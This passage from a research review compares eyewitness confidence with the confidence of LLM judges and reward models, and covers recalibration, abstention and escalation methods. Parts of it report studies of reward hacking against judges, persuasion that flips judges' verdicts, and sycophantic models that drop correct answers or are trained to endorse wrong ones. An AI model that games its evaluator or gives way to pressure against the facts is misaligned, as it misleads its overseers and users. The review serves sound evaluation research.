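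Optimisation probably didn't cause the overconfidence. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9–10% throughout the hard-problem run, whereas reward hacking should have pushed it up. The problems themselves were the more likely cause, since Agnihotri and Kapoor chose ones the policy usually failed to solve. The reward in this run also included partial credit for the steps before the first error, so the policy was not trained purely on the judge's confidence.

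These runs are encouraging, but they put only mild pressure on the judge. The policy was much weaker than the judge, with 1.7 billion parameters to the judge's 26 billion or so. Accuracy rose by less than 5 points, and 100 steps may be too few for the policy to find the judge's weaknesses. Agnihotri and Kapoor used one random seed, one policy and only mathematics. All the verdicts were pointwise, so the results don't show what happens to margins between pairs. They also didn't train against an ordinary reward model, where researchers have most often seen overoptimisation.

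### When acceptance stops being informative

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) is closer to a case in which a judge's verdicts fail under training, and its title sums up the outcome. In its case study, one model writes answers, judges them without a reference answer and then learns from the resulting preferences. A hidden answer key, not used in training, shows which final answers are correct. The main measure is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. If this gap widens, the judge's acceptance rate increasingly overstates the model's accuracy.

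The paper also separately tracks how often the judge accepts correct and incorrect answers, which shows what kind of failure has occurred. Suppose half the answers are correct throughout training. At first, the judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the incorrect ones. By the end, it accepts 98% and 82%. The overall acceptance rate has risen from 60% to 90% although the answers have not improved, and the share of accepted answers that are correct has fallen from 75% to 54%.

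Recalibration could lower the probability assigned to an accepted answer from 0.75 to 0.54, but it couldn't restore the judge's earlier ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Acceptance used to triple the odds that an answer was right and now multiplies them by only 1.2. On Agnihotri and Kapoor's hard problems, by contrast, the judge could still tell right answers from wrong ones, and what needed correcting was mainly its confidence scale.

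The paper suggests estimating the risk before training starts by multiplying the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts by the share of answers that are wrong. The result is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, which are the ones that can earn undeserved rewards in training. It is 15% in the example. It was about 8% on the hard problems, although those answers came from a policy already in training. The score is meant only to rank situations by risk, and it can't predict how quickly a policy will find more such answers.

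Self-play also makes failures harder to diagnose. Because the same model writes and judges, a higher acceptance rate may mean that the answers have become more persuasive or, unless the judging copy stays fixed, that the judge has become more lenient. Scoring the final answers with the original judge would separate the two.

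## Repeated questioning and feedback

Repeating a question can also make confidence less informative, even if the material hasn't changed and no policy has been trained against the judge. This is a particular problem with witnesses because they remember the first lineup.

### Testing a witness only once

In *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once* (2021), Wixted, Wells, Loftus and Garrett argue that nobody should ask a witness to identify the same suspect twice, whether in a second lineup or in court. The advice has support from both sides of the dispute over first confidence, since Garrett also co-wrote the main critique of relying on confident witnesses.

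The Association for Psychological Science's *One and Done* explains that to decide whether a man in a lineup is the culprit, a witness has to compare his face with a memory of the crime. The comparison creates a memory of the face, even if the witness decides that the man is innocent. At the next test his face feels more familiar, and the witness may forget that the familiarity comes from the lineup.

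A first lineup can therefore make an innocent suspect more familiar, much as a search with a sketch can. At the threshold that Semmler and colleagues estimated for short distances, adding 1 to familiarity raises the share of innocent suspects whom witnesses would confidently identify from 0.9% to 8.7%. A lineup also makes guilty suspects more familiar, and the same increase raises the share of them whom witnesses would confidently identify from 26% to 64%. Witnesses would therefore make far more confident identifications, but if half the suspects are guilty, the accuracy of those identifications falls from 97% to 88%.

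The association describes a Texas case in which a witness's first and last memory tests gave opposite results. In January 1998, a woman near Dallas saw two men enter a neighbour's house shortly before someone shot the neighbour dead. She told the police that one of the men was white and had shoulder-length hair. The police later showed her a lineup that included Charles Don Flores, a Hispanic man with a crew cut, and she identified no one. At his trial in 1999 she confidently identified Flores, and he was still on death row when the 2021 paper appeared.

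Wixted says that the witness's evidence, properly understood, points toward innocence. Her description supports this better than her rejection of the lineup does, because rejections are generally less informative than picks. The police also had her hypnotised before the lineup, so outside influence may have affected even that first test.

The best-known case combines repeated testing with encouragement. In 1984, a man broke into Jennifer Thompson's apartment in Burlington, North Carolina, and raped her. She studied his face so that she could identify him later. The police showed her six photographs, and after several minutes she picked Ronald Cotton. A detective told her that she had done well. At a live lineup, she hesitated between two men before picking Cotton, who was the only man in the lineup whose photograph she had seen. The police then told her that she had chosen the same person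 both times.

Thompson was certain by the trial that Cotton was her attacker, and the jury convicted him. At a second trial in 1987, she saw Bobby Poole, her actual attacker, and didn't recognise him. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA tests cleared him in 1995 and identified Poole. Thompson's hesitation at the first two identification tests was a better guide to her memory than her certainty in court.

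### What feedback does to a witness's confidence

The psychologists Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield tested remarks like the detective's in a 1998 experiment in which every participant had picked the wrong person from a set of photographs. Some then heard, "Good, you identified the suspect". Compared with the other participants, they later remembered being more certain when they made the pick and having had a better view. So asking witnesses afterwards how sure they were at the time doesn't recover their first confidence.

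According to a 2014 review by Steblay, Wells and Douglass, confirmation raises witnesses' confidence in mistaken picks by about one standard deviation. The average mistaken witness who receives confirmation is therefore more confident than about 84% of mistaken witnesses who receive no feedback. Confidence in correct picks rises less, so confirmation makes it harder to tell correct witnesses from mistaken ones by their confidence.

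In *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups*, Bell, Menne and Buchner (2026) showed 1,565 people a staged assault by four men and then four lineups, two of which contained a culprit. After each decision, and before the confidence rating, they told participants either that they had done very well or that most people had given a different answer. This feedback did not depend on whether the decision was right. The table shows how often people then rated their confidence above 70%.

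| Person picked | After negative feedback | After positive feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit | 39% | 60% |
| Innocent suspect | 18% | 50% |
| Filler | 11% | 35% |

About 32% of all picks were correct, whether the feedback was positive or negative. Among highly confident picks, 61% were correct after negative feedback but only 43% after positive feedback. Lineup researchers usually exclude picks of fillers, which raises these last two figures to 87% and 77%.

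Feedback damaged discrimination much less than calibration. The AUROC for all picks, calculated from the three confidence levels in the published counts, is 0.65 after negative feedback and 0.62 after positive feedback. Someone who knew what feedback each witness had heard could therefore correct much of the damage. Bell and colleagues had no group without feedback, so their figures can't show how informative confidence would have been if recorded before feedback.

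Their main aim was to test a model that resembles the simpler of the two Houston models but also allows for witnesses who pick a suspect because he stands out. The estimated probability of recognising the culprit was 0.30 after either kind of feedback, and the estimated probability of guessing was 0.54 after negative feedback and 0.56 after positive feedback. Feedback made high confidence more common after both recognition and guesses. Because the feedback came after the decision, it couldn't have changed what led to the pick, so the stable estimates help check the model but don't show anything new about memory.

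### Three ways to ask a model again

After an LLM judge gives a verdict, a developer can send the same pair in a new conversation, ask a second question in the same conversation, or tell the judge whether its verdict was right. In a new conversation, the judge has the same weights but no record of its earlier verdict, so the first verdict doesn't affect the second. In the other two cases, the judge processes the whole conversation again before answering, so its first verdict becomes part of the evidence.

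The developer can also save the judge's first verdict and confidence exactly, which is impossible with a witness's memory, and challenge the judge in a copy of the conversation. An ordinary reward model can't hold a conversation, and it returns the same scores for the same text, apart from tiny numerical differences.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured a model's confidence without letting it remember its first answer. They found that showing a model its first answer made it more confident in that answer and less likely to change it. The same models also gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice, so they could be too easily swayed by disagreement even though they were stubborn when left alone.

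A judge can give a different verdict when asked again in a fresh query, even though it has no memory of the first. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine recent LLM judges with exact repeats, random strings added to the prompt, and arguments in both orders. On average, 2% to 9% of a judge's verdicts changed across these tests. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeatedly asked an older model, GPT-4o-mini, for pairwise verdicts and found it far less consistent on coding questions. Its flip rate was 28% to 46% on three coding questions, compared with 0% to 4% on three knowledge questions.

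Variation in a judge's verdicts across repeated runs indicates how settled the judge is. When a judge reasons before its verdict, it can give the verdict token near-certain probability in each run even though the verdicts split 70–30 across runs. But agreement across runs isn't independent evidence of accuracy, because every run can make the same mistake.

### A second question in the same conversation

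Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked three 2024 models to reconsider their answers without telling them whether those answers were right. Answers that a model kept were more accurate than those it changed. Still, GPT-4-turbo and Mistral Large 2 often did worse overall the second time, because they changed too many correct answers.

How often a model changed its answer depended heavily on the follow-up prompts. On 187 questions about cause and effect, Mistral kept only 13% of its answers after "Please think again carefully". It kept 98% when the researchers first asked for its confidence and then explained that they always ask models to double-check. A model's tendency to keep its answers can't be a stable measure of confidence if changing the prompt affects it that much.

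Stated confidence could rise without any gain in accuracy, as it does in witnesses. GPT-4o stated a confidence of at least 95 for 40% of its first answers and 66% of its second answers, while its accuracy stayed at 67%. GPT-4-turbo became more confident and less accurate.

Some newer models improve when questioned again. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on questions about computer-generated images, where the code that drew each image determines the correct answer. It then followed each model's answer with either an unsupported claim from the user or a control message that made no claim. The published figures imply that after the control message, Gemini 3.8 Flash corrected about 22% of its wrong answers and abandoned about 2% of its right ones, while GPT-5.6 Luna corrected about 2% and abandoned none. Repetition by itself therefore doesn't necessarily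 make verdicts worse, although these figures don't measure whether confidence remained informative.

Asking a model for a confidence score can change its later answers. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models faced several rounds of persuasion, with or without rating their confidence alongside each answer. Asking for the rating made them less resistant on average in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. Developers who want to compare a judge's verdicts before and after a challenge should therefore collect the first confidence score in a separate copy of the conversation.

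### How a challenge moves answers and confidence

A challenge usually combines disagreement with an alternative answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the two. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 short factual questions, getting 119 right, and then received one of several messages. The table shows how it responded.

| Second message | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Accuracy afterwards |
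|---|---|---|---|
| Answer again | 0 | 5 | 57% |
| Yes, that's correct; answer again | 2 | 8 | 56.5% |
| I think that's wrong (no alternative) | 12 | 71 | 30% |
| The right answer, stated plainly | 57 | 10 | 83% |
| A wrong answer, stated plainly | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |

Disagreement alone made the model's answers unstable, but when the model was given an alternative answer, that alternative determined which answer it switched to. It adopted right and wrong alternatives at about equal rates, changing 70% of its wrong answers when the alternative was right and 65% of its right answers when the alternative was wrong. A changed answer was therefore no sign that the model had found an error.

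An alternative answer can sway a model without being attributed to a speaker. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models switched answers 92% of the time when a wrong answer simply appeared in the text, compared with 51% when one named speaker gave it. Before switching, the models had given the correct answer an average probability of 0.90, and afterwards they gave their new, wrong answer 0.92, so their confidence alone would barely reveal the change.

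Answers given with lower first confidence were more likely to flip, but the relationship was too weak to identify which answers would survive a challenge (median AUROC 0.62). *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* similarly found that models were easier to persuade when their initial confidence was lower.

Tran measured a model's confidence in four ways, before and after telling it that its answer was wrong and offering a false alternative. The first measure was the model's stated confidence, and the second was the likelihood of its answer, calculated from its token probabilities. The third was a probe that Tran fitted to the hidden states behind the first answers and then left unchanged. For the fourth, P(True), Tran asked the model separately whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

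| Measure | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Likelihood of the answer | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Probe | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| P(True) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Three of the measures separated right first answers from wrong ones well, but only P(True) still did so after the challenge. When the model abandoned a right answer for a wrong one, P(True) fell by an average of 0.85, so the model was repeating the user's answer while assigning it almost no probability of being true. Stated confidence fell by an average of 0.17 after the challenge and by 0.10 after a plain request to answer again, so most of its fall had little to do with the user's disagreement.

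The better ECE for stated confidence is also misleading, because this model's average confidence stayed about 0.3 below its accuracy both times.

The exact pattern comes from one small model. On four others, the measures also disagreed but moved in different ways. Tran had preregistered two hypotheses about confidence under persuasion, and neither passed its test, so the table is exploratory. The table is still a good reason not to treat a change in one measure as a change in "the model's confidence".

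A model can also become more confident when it gives way. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two reasoning models debated questions about cause and effect. A model that accepted its opponent's answer often became considerably more confident, and one that defended its own didn't become less confident. But debate also corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with over 90% confidence. Another model's argument, unlike the detective's praise of Thompson, can contain a good reason to change a verdict.

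Jawaid and colleagues found a similar difference between real and staged disagreement. When a model saw other models' real answers, it corrected an extra 9% to 35% of its wrong answers, depending on the model. Five of the ten models showed no clear increase in abandoned right answers. When three invented peers agreed with one another, every model abandoned more right answers than with the real peers, and GPT-5.6 Luna abandoned an extra 61%.

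### Whose answer was it?

A witness may recognize someone from a lineup and mistakenly remember seeing them at the crime. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested whether language models similarly confuse what they have read with what they have written. Six models read some complete word pairs and supplied the second word of others. They then said whether each second word had come from the user or from themselves, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

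When asked about the source immediately after each pair, the models always recognised their own words, and they were more confident when their judgments were correct. In a second experiment, the source questions came after all the pairs, and accuracy fell to 66% for the user's words and 48% for the models' own. After the researchers controlled for model and condition, accuracy no longer predicted confidence. The delay consisted only of additional text in the conversation, since the passage of time doesn't affect text a model can still read.

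Feedback on each source judgment brought accuracy to about 57% for both kinds of words, but further weakened the link between confidence and accuracy in most models. For Llama 3.3 70B, the link reversed across all trials combined, so wrong judgments tended to have higher confidence. For words from the user alone, however, the link grew stronger. The reversal came from differences in confidence between the two kinds of words, so it isn't evidence that feedback generally reverses the link.

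A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer is presented as its own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed identical answers to multiple-choice questions either in the user's message or in the model's own turn. Six open models then rated how likely each answer was to be correct. On average, their confidence was higher for answers in their own turn, by 16 points with P(True), 18 points with a stated percentage and 27 points with phrases such as "somewhat high". GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points.

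The ECE was lower when answers appeared in the user's message instead of the model's own turn, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answers that way. Part of the gain is automatic because the models rated all four options, three of which were wrong, so anything that lowers confidence will reduce the error. The prompts that asked for percentages also changed "your answer" to "the answer", so the location of the answer wasn't the only difference. The bias still persisted on school mathematics and other questions without listed options, where confidence averaged 8 to 20 points higher for answers in the model's own turn.

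A judge that writes "A" and then states its confidence may have the same problem, since it is rating its own verdict. Using the probability of the verdict token avoids this because the model has not yet written a verdict. Asking for the probability that A is better, with no verdict first, should avoid it too. We can't tell from this experiment whether either method makes confidence on pairs more informative.

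### Training a model to agree

Feedback can also change a model permanently if developers train it to agree with users. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for endorsing planted wrong answers, penalised it for contradicting them, and offered a smaller bonus for sounding certain. After 750 training steps, Sahoo measured the probabilities the model gave to the options in 1,000 multiple-choice questions.

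Despite the paper's title, calibration hardly changed. The ECE was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 after ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers and 0.103 after training on agreement. The last difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Accuracy was 55.6% before the agreement training and 54.9% after it.

This result doesn't rule out harm from agreement training. The original model often corrected planted errors, and Sahoo thinks this resistance limited the effect of a short training run. The measurement also used the model's immediate choice among four options, whereas agreement training may do more harm after a user has expressed an opinion. So far, there is no good evidence here that such training makes first confidence less reliable.

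### Judges who face a challenge or see an earlier score

*Jagged Judges* comes closest to testing the problem on judges themselves. It recorded each judge's first verdict, then challenged it with mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to expert authority or a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. Some challenges continued for ten turns, and in one version another language model adapted its arguments to the judge's replies. The tasks included spotting unsafe responses, toxic language and AI-written text.

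On two-way verdicts such as "safe" or "unsafe", mild doubt changed 14% of verdicts after one turn, and the false consensus changed 32%. After ten turns, the adaptive persuader had changed 55%. Verdicts on a five-point scale were steadier at first, but 45% had moved by at least two points after ten turns with the persuader. Because the test used borderline cases, judges would probably change their verdicts less often on ordinary ones. In one check on a more typical sample, the share of verdicts changed by the simpler challenges was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the adaptive persuader was just as effective.

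A judge that was stable on fresh queries could still change many verdicts under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 changed only 2% of its verdicts when the prompt varied trivially, the lowest rate of the nine judges, but 44% under sustained pressure. Verdicts were most likely to change on items where the nine judges had disagreed before any challenge. This disagreement was the best predictor of a change, with an average correlation of 0.59 in absolute value, compared with 0.42 for consistency across exact repeats.

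Where correct labels were available, 56% to 63% of verdict changes under the scripted challenges moved away from the correct label, as did 70% under the adaptive persuader. *Jagged Judges* takes this as a sign that the tendency to agree outweighs accurate reassessment. A simpler explanation, that judges change verdicts at random and are right more often than wrong to begin with, fits the scripted results nearly as well. If a judge is right on 60 of 100 items and changes half its verdicts at random, it loses 30 right verdicts and corrects 20 wrong ones. Then 60% of the changes are harmful, even though the judge is equally likely to change a right verdict and a wrong one.

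Jawaid and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by reporting separate rates for right and wrong answers. After an unsupported claim, Grok 4.6 changed an extra 11% of its right answers and corrected an extra 28% of its wrong ones, compared with the control. Claude Sonnet 5 changed an extra 66% of its right answers and corrected an extra 53% of its wrong ones. Only Grok's extra changes were more frequent among its wrong answers than its right ones.

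These were all verdicts on single items or answers to questions. Neither study challenged a judge's choice between two responses or reported how a judge's stated confidence changed. We therefore don't know whether a large first margin or verdict probability predicts that a pairwise verdict will survive a challenge, or whether confidence after the challenge predicts accuracy. The question-answering results suggest that we should distrust confidence stated after a challenge, but we can't tell from them how much.

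*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tests the hypothesis that models concede more readily when a user rebuts their answer than when they see their own answer and the rival answer side by side and pick the more accurate one. A pairwise judge starts with the side-by-side format, so its first verdict should at least be free of conversational pressure. A reply to that verdict would introduce the pressure.

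An earlier score in the prompt can bias even a judge's first verdict. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, they told the models that the text was a revision and gave a previous score, drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades than they did without this information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average grade fell by 0.71, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points.

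Kapetanovic and colleagues describe this as anchoring, in which later estimates shift toward an earlier number. Their token probability results don't quite fit that description, because the size of the earlier score made little difference. The judges may have reacted mostly to the information that the text had failed before. Neither telling them to ignore that information nor having them reason first reduced the effect on grades.

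In a test on company data with human labels, an earlier wrong label caused judges to switch to it on 10% of the items they had otherwise classified correctly. It also prevented 48% of the corrections they would have made. A judge's confidence in such a verdict may be the first it has given, but the earlier label has already contaminated it.

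## Recalibrating, abstaining and passing a case on

When a judge's first confidence predicts its accuracy imperfectly, a developer can rescale the confidence, discard the doubtful verdicts, or pass the doubtful cases to a stronger judge or a person. All three methods normally require labelled cases, and they can fail when later cases differ in kind from the labelled ones.

### Correcting the scale

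The usual correction is Platt scaling, which Peng and colleagues fitted for WildReward. It converts a score or margin m into a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−(am + b))). The developer chooses a and b to make the outcomes of some labelled verdicts as probable as possible. For a margin between two responses, b should be 0, because swapping the responses turns m into −m and the two probabilities must add up to 1.

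Platt scaling can turn an unjustified 0.95 into 0.75, but it keeps the verdicts in the same order whenever a is positive, so it can't move a confident wrong verdict below a less confident right one. Landesberg corrected GPT-5's scores with a more flexible method that also never reversed their order. Among pairs without ties, the right response scored higher 66.3% of the time before the correction and 66.5% afterwards. Another correction, which used extra features and could reverse the order, lowered this to 58.8%.

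*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* suggests refitting the constants on 50 to 200 fresh labels when the domain changes, and estimates that this usually removes 80–90% of the calibration gap. This is a practitioner's rule of thumb, but it is consistent with Agnihotri and Kapoor's result, in which 100 labels removed 84% of a reward model's ECE.

### Correcting for a new base rate

For pointwise verdicts, sometimes only the share of good answers has changed. The judge's probabilities can then be corrected without refitting anything. If the share was π₁ in the labelled data and is π₂ now, then

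new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(π₂/(1 − π₂)) − ln(π₁/(1 − π₁)).

Suppose a developer calibrates a judge on answers of which 36% are correct, then uses it on hard problems where only 17% of answers are correct. The judge gives an answer a 0.8 probability of being correct, which is log-odds of 1.39. The correction subtracts 1.01, leaving 0.38, or a probability of 0.59.

The formula assumes that the spread of scores within good answers and within bad answers stays the same as before. This assumption failed for Agnihotri and Kapoor's decision judge, which gave high scores to bad programs much more often than to bad mathematics answers. Starting from the judge's 87% accuracy at high confidence in mathematics, the formula predicts 95% for code, but the actual accuracy was 74%.

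The new base rate usually comes from a random sample of labels. If the true rate is 17%, an estimate from 100 labels will typically be within about 7 percentage points of it. Pairwise verdicts with the responses in random order don't need this base-rate correction.

### Correcting continuously

If labels keep arriving, a developer can keep updating the correction. *MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) does this for a group of language models that answer questions and state their confidence. (The name is an acronym, unrelated to the margin between two scores.) The method divides each model's stated confidence into three bands and tracks recent accuracy and average confidence in each. If a model has been right 60% of the time at an average confidence of 90%, the method multiplies its next stated confidence in that band by 0.67, so 90% becomes 60%. Each band mainly reflects its last 25 or so answers, and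 bands with few answers also draw on the model's other bands.

In the main tests, nine models moved from easier programming questions to a harder set, BigCodeBench, where their uncorrected ECE was 66.8%. MARGIN cut this to 13.0% when the models came from one easier set and 11.9% when they came from another. The best of five other online methods given the same labels, a version of Platt scaling updated after every answer, did nearly as well, at 15.3% and 13.4%. Methods that averaged over the last 200 answers had ECEs of about 38% to 44%, probably because their averages still included the easy questions.

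MARGIN did not always beat the other methods. When the questions changed from science to business, it clearly beat four of the five, but its lead over online Platt scaling (2.85% against 3.17%) could have been due to chance. When they changed from school to competition mathematics, it clearly beat only online Platt scaling. On stricter tests of the same programs, it had no clear advantage over any of the five. On BigCodeBench with no earlier history, four of the five had errors about 4 to 9 points lower than MARGIN's.

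Armstrong tested models' confidence in their own answers, not preference judgments, and most of the labels came from running code, which is faster and cheaper than collecting human preferences. The choice of cases to label also matters. When only the most confident model's answer to each question was labeled, MARGIN's ECE on BigCodeBench rose by about 30 to 34 points. A developer who labels only a judge's doubtful verdicts could have a similar problem, because the correction for confident verdicts would go out of date.

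### Accepting only the confident verdicts

A judge can also abstain. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) propose a way to decide which pairwise verdicts to accept while keeping the error rate among the accepted ones below a chosen level.

1. Show the judge the pair in both orders, separately, and read the probability that A is better each time from the tokens "A" and "B".
2. Average the two probabilities to get p.
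3. Calculate the entropy, −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)], which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when p is 0.5.
4. On labelled pairs, find the highest entropy threshold at which (errors among accepted pairs + 1) / (number of accepted pairs) is no more than the target.
5. Accept new verdicts whose entropy is at or below that threshold.

Averaging the two orders lowers confidence that comes only from position. In an earlier example, a judge with a strong bias gave A a probability of 0.92 when A came first and 0.18 when it came second. The average is 0.55 and the entropy 0.69, so the judge would abstain. If it had given A 0.95 in both orders, the entropy would be 0.20. Entropy always falls as the averaged confidence rises, so the threshold could equally be a minimum confidence.

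The extra 1 in step 4 allows for an error on the next case. At a target of 10%, 60 accepted labelled pairs may include at most five errors.

Badshah and colleagues tested four open models on three sets of human preferences, using 1,000 labelled pairs to set the threshold and another 1,000 to test it. Over 1,000 random splits, the average error among accepted verdicts was between 0.097 and 0.099 for every model on every set, just under the target of 0.10. The share of verdicts accepted ranged from 25% for the smallest model on MT-Bench to 98% for a larger one on RewardBench.

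The method accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as a simpler threshold that used confidence from a single order and didn't add 1 to the error count. The 2.4-fold increase was for the smallest model on MT-Bench, where the share of verdicts accepted rose from 10.2% to 24.6%. With the same confidence scores, adding 1 can only make the rule stricter, so the gain almost certainly came from averaging the two orders. The new method accepted fewer verdicts in two of the twelve combinations, but in those two the error rate under the simpler threshold rose to 11% or 12%.

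The confidence still wasn't well calibrated after averaging, with an ECE between 6% and 17%, but a threshold only requires it to rank cases usefully. Averaging improved AUROC, which measures this ranking, in all twelve combinations compared with a single order, by 0.001 to 0.073.

### Why the labelled cases must match

The guarantee assumes that the labelled pairs and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. If so, verdicts below the threshold should be wrong as often on the new pairs as they were on the labelled ones.

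Training a policy against the judge breaks this condition because the new responses come from a different distribution. In the noisy-judge model, if we accept every verdict with a margin above 2, about 4% of the accepted verdicts are wrong. If the judge's error doubles on the new policy's responses, that share rises to 24%. We would need new labels to detect the increase.

Even the choice of labelled pairs can break the condition. Badshah and colleagues left out pairs that people had called ties. A developer can't remove such pairs from new work in advance, so a threshold set without them may not suit the full workload.

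The proof also has a gap. It treats a new pair as interchangeable with the labelled pairs after the threshold has been set, but only the labelled pairs were used to set it. Suppose a judge is wrong half the time, whatever its entropy. At least once in about 1,000 calibrations, its ten most confident labelled verdicts will all be right by luck, and the rule will accept some new verdicts. Half of those will be wrong, even though the labelled and new pairs are exchangeable. Luck matters much less with a good judge and 1,000 labels, and the measured error rates, which were close to the target, are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

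### A stricter rule, and a better order

The error rate can also exceed 10% in many individual splits even when the average is just under 10%. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) aim to keep the error rate below the target in at least 90% of calibrations. They start with the strictest confidence threshold and lower it in steps. At each step they calculate the highest error rate reasonably compatible with the errors seen so far, and stop before that rate exceeds the target. With a target of 10% and no errors yet, this rule needs at least 22 accepted labelled cases, compared with 10 under the previous rule.

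One way to score confidence is to prompt the judge five times, each time with example preferences from a different annotator, and average the probabilities. For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, this raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72. But examples with random labels raised it to 0.71, so most of the gain there came from varying the prompt rather than from imitating different people.

If the order itself is poor, a developer can train a second model to improve it. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, run the judge with many different sets of example preferences and feed the resulting probabilities into a small neural network. The network learns to give higher confidence to verdicts that agree with people than to verdicts that don't. If c₁ is its confidence in a verdict that agrees and c₂ its confidence in one that doesn't, the loss is

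ln(1 + e^(−(c₁ − c₂ − γ)/0.1)),

where γ is the gap it should leave between them. A wide gap is harder to achieve on noisy labels, but it makes the learned order more likely to hold on new cases. Training therefore adjusts γ by adding a penalty that grows with the network's weights and shrinks as γ increases.

For three judges on four datasets, the method had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.79. These were 0.01 to 0.07 higher than those of the same network trained without a gap, which is the fairest comparison because both used the labelled data. The method takes a lot of compute because it runs the judge on every possible set of examples for each new pair. With five example preferences from each of five annotators, there are 155 such sets.

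Jin and colleagues then used the learned confidence in the stricter rule, with a target of 85% agreement with people. The rule should have met this target in about 90% of random splits. With one sequence of judges, it did so in 94.8% of splits on AlpacaEval and 92.7% on Chatbot Arena, but in only 79.2% on a summary dataset and 51.6% on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Other confidence scores did worse.

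They blame confidence scores that don't rise steadily with agreement. But the rule stops at the first threshold that fails, so badly ordered scores should mainly reduce the number of accepted verdicts. Another possible cause is the sequence of judges. Later judges receive only the pairs on which earlier judges had low confidence, so a threshold set on ordinary pairs would be too lenient for those pairs.

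### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge

Jung and colleagues used such a sequence to save money. Mistral-7B judged each pair of summaries first, GPT-3.5 judged the pairs on which Mistral-7B's confidence was low, and GPT-4-turbo judged the pairs still unresolved or abstained. The sequence reached 90% agreement with the majority of annotators in 90.8% of splits. It accepted verdicts on 56% of pairs, and more than half of those verdicts came from the two cheaper judges. When GPT-4-turbo judged every pair, agreement never reached 90%.

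Li and colleagues sent the pairs on which JEV was less confident to GPT-6. On 1,610 new pairs, they sent 31% to GPT-6, and the two judges together were 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of its cost. This worked because JEV, when confident, was about as accurate as GPT-6. In a later test on two harder kinds of work, they had to send 74% of pairs to GPT-6 to match its accuracy, and saved only a quarter of the cost.

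They also show why a threshold should include a safety margin. With about 100 labels, choosing the threshold that looked best carried a 45% risk of accuracy falling more than two points below GPT-6's. Using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy cut that risk to about 5%.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares three first judges, with Claude Opus as the stronger one.

| First judge | Test | Pairs passed on | Points behind Opus alone |
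|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | LLMBar | 80% | 1 or less |
| Jev 1.14 | LLMBar | 10% | 1.0 |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | LLMBar | 17% | 0 |
| Kev-4B | JudgeBench | 67% | 5 |
| Jev 1.14 | JudgeBench | 60% | 2.1 |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | JudgeBench | 41% | 2.9 |

Using the confidence of Kev-4B, the weakest of the three, to choose which pairs to pass on still beat choosing the same number at random, by 1.5 to 5 points. But this saves little when most cases go to the expensive judge anyway.

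Uncertain cases can also be passed on during training. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to score most pairs of a policy's responses and sent the uncertain pairs to a reasoning judge. This was more accurate than sending the same number of random pairs, and it improved the trained policy. It can still miss some reward hacking, because a response that exploits the reward model may win by a large margin, in which case the pair isn't sent to the judge.

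Escalation also helps only if the stronger judge is better on the cases it receives. Li and colleagues found that every LLM judge they tested was confident but close to chance in accuracy when judging prose without a reference text. A person would be a better choice for such cases, if people agree on the answer.

Low confidence also doesn't show how much quality a mistake would lose. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four responses to each prompt and used the gap between the top two scores to choose which prompts to check. This was hardly better than choosing at random. The top score was tied 99% of the time in one sample, and the judge's mistakes tended to lose more quality when the gap was large. Asking GPT-5 for a range around each score worked better. Checking the quarter of prompts with the widest ranges achieved 26% of the possible gain over random checking, compared with 5% when prompts were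 chosen by the gap between scores.

### A recording procedure

The evidence supports a short procedure for recording first confidence on pairs.

1. **Choose the readout in advance.** For a reward model, record both scores and their margin. For an LLM judge, record the probabilities of the verdict tokens, along with the probability of writing anything else. If the service doesn't supply token probabilities, ask for the probability that A is better as a single number. Where both are available, compare them on labelled pairs.
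2. **Use both orders.** Show an LLM judge each order in a new conversation, save both readings and average them. Treat the pair as doubtful if the verdict flips.
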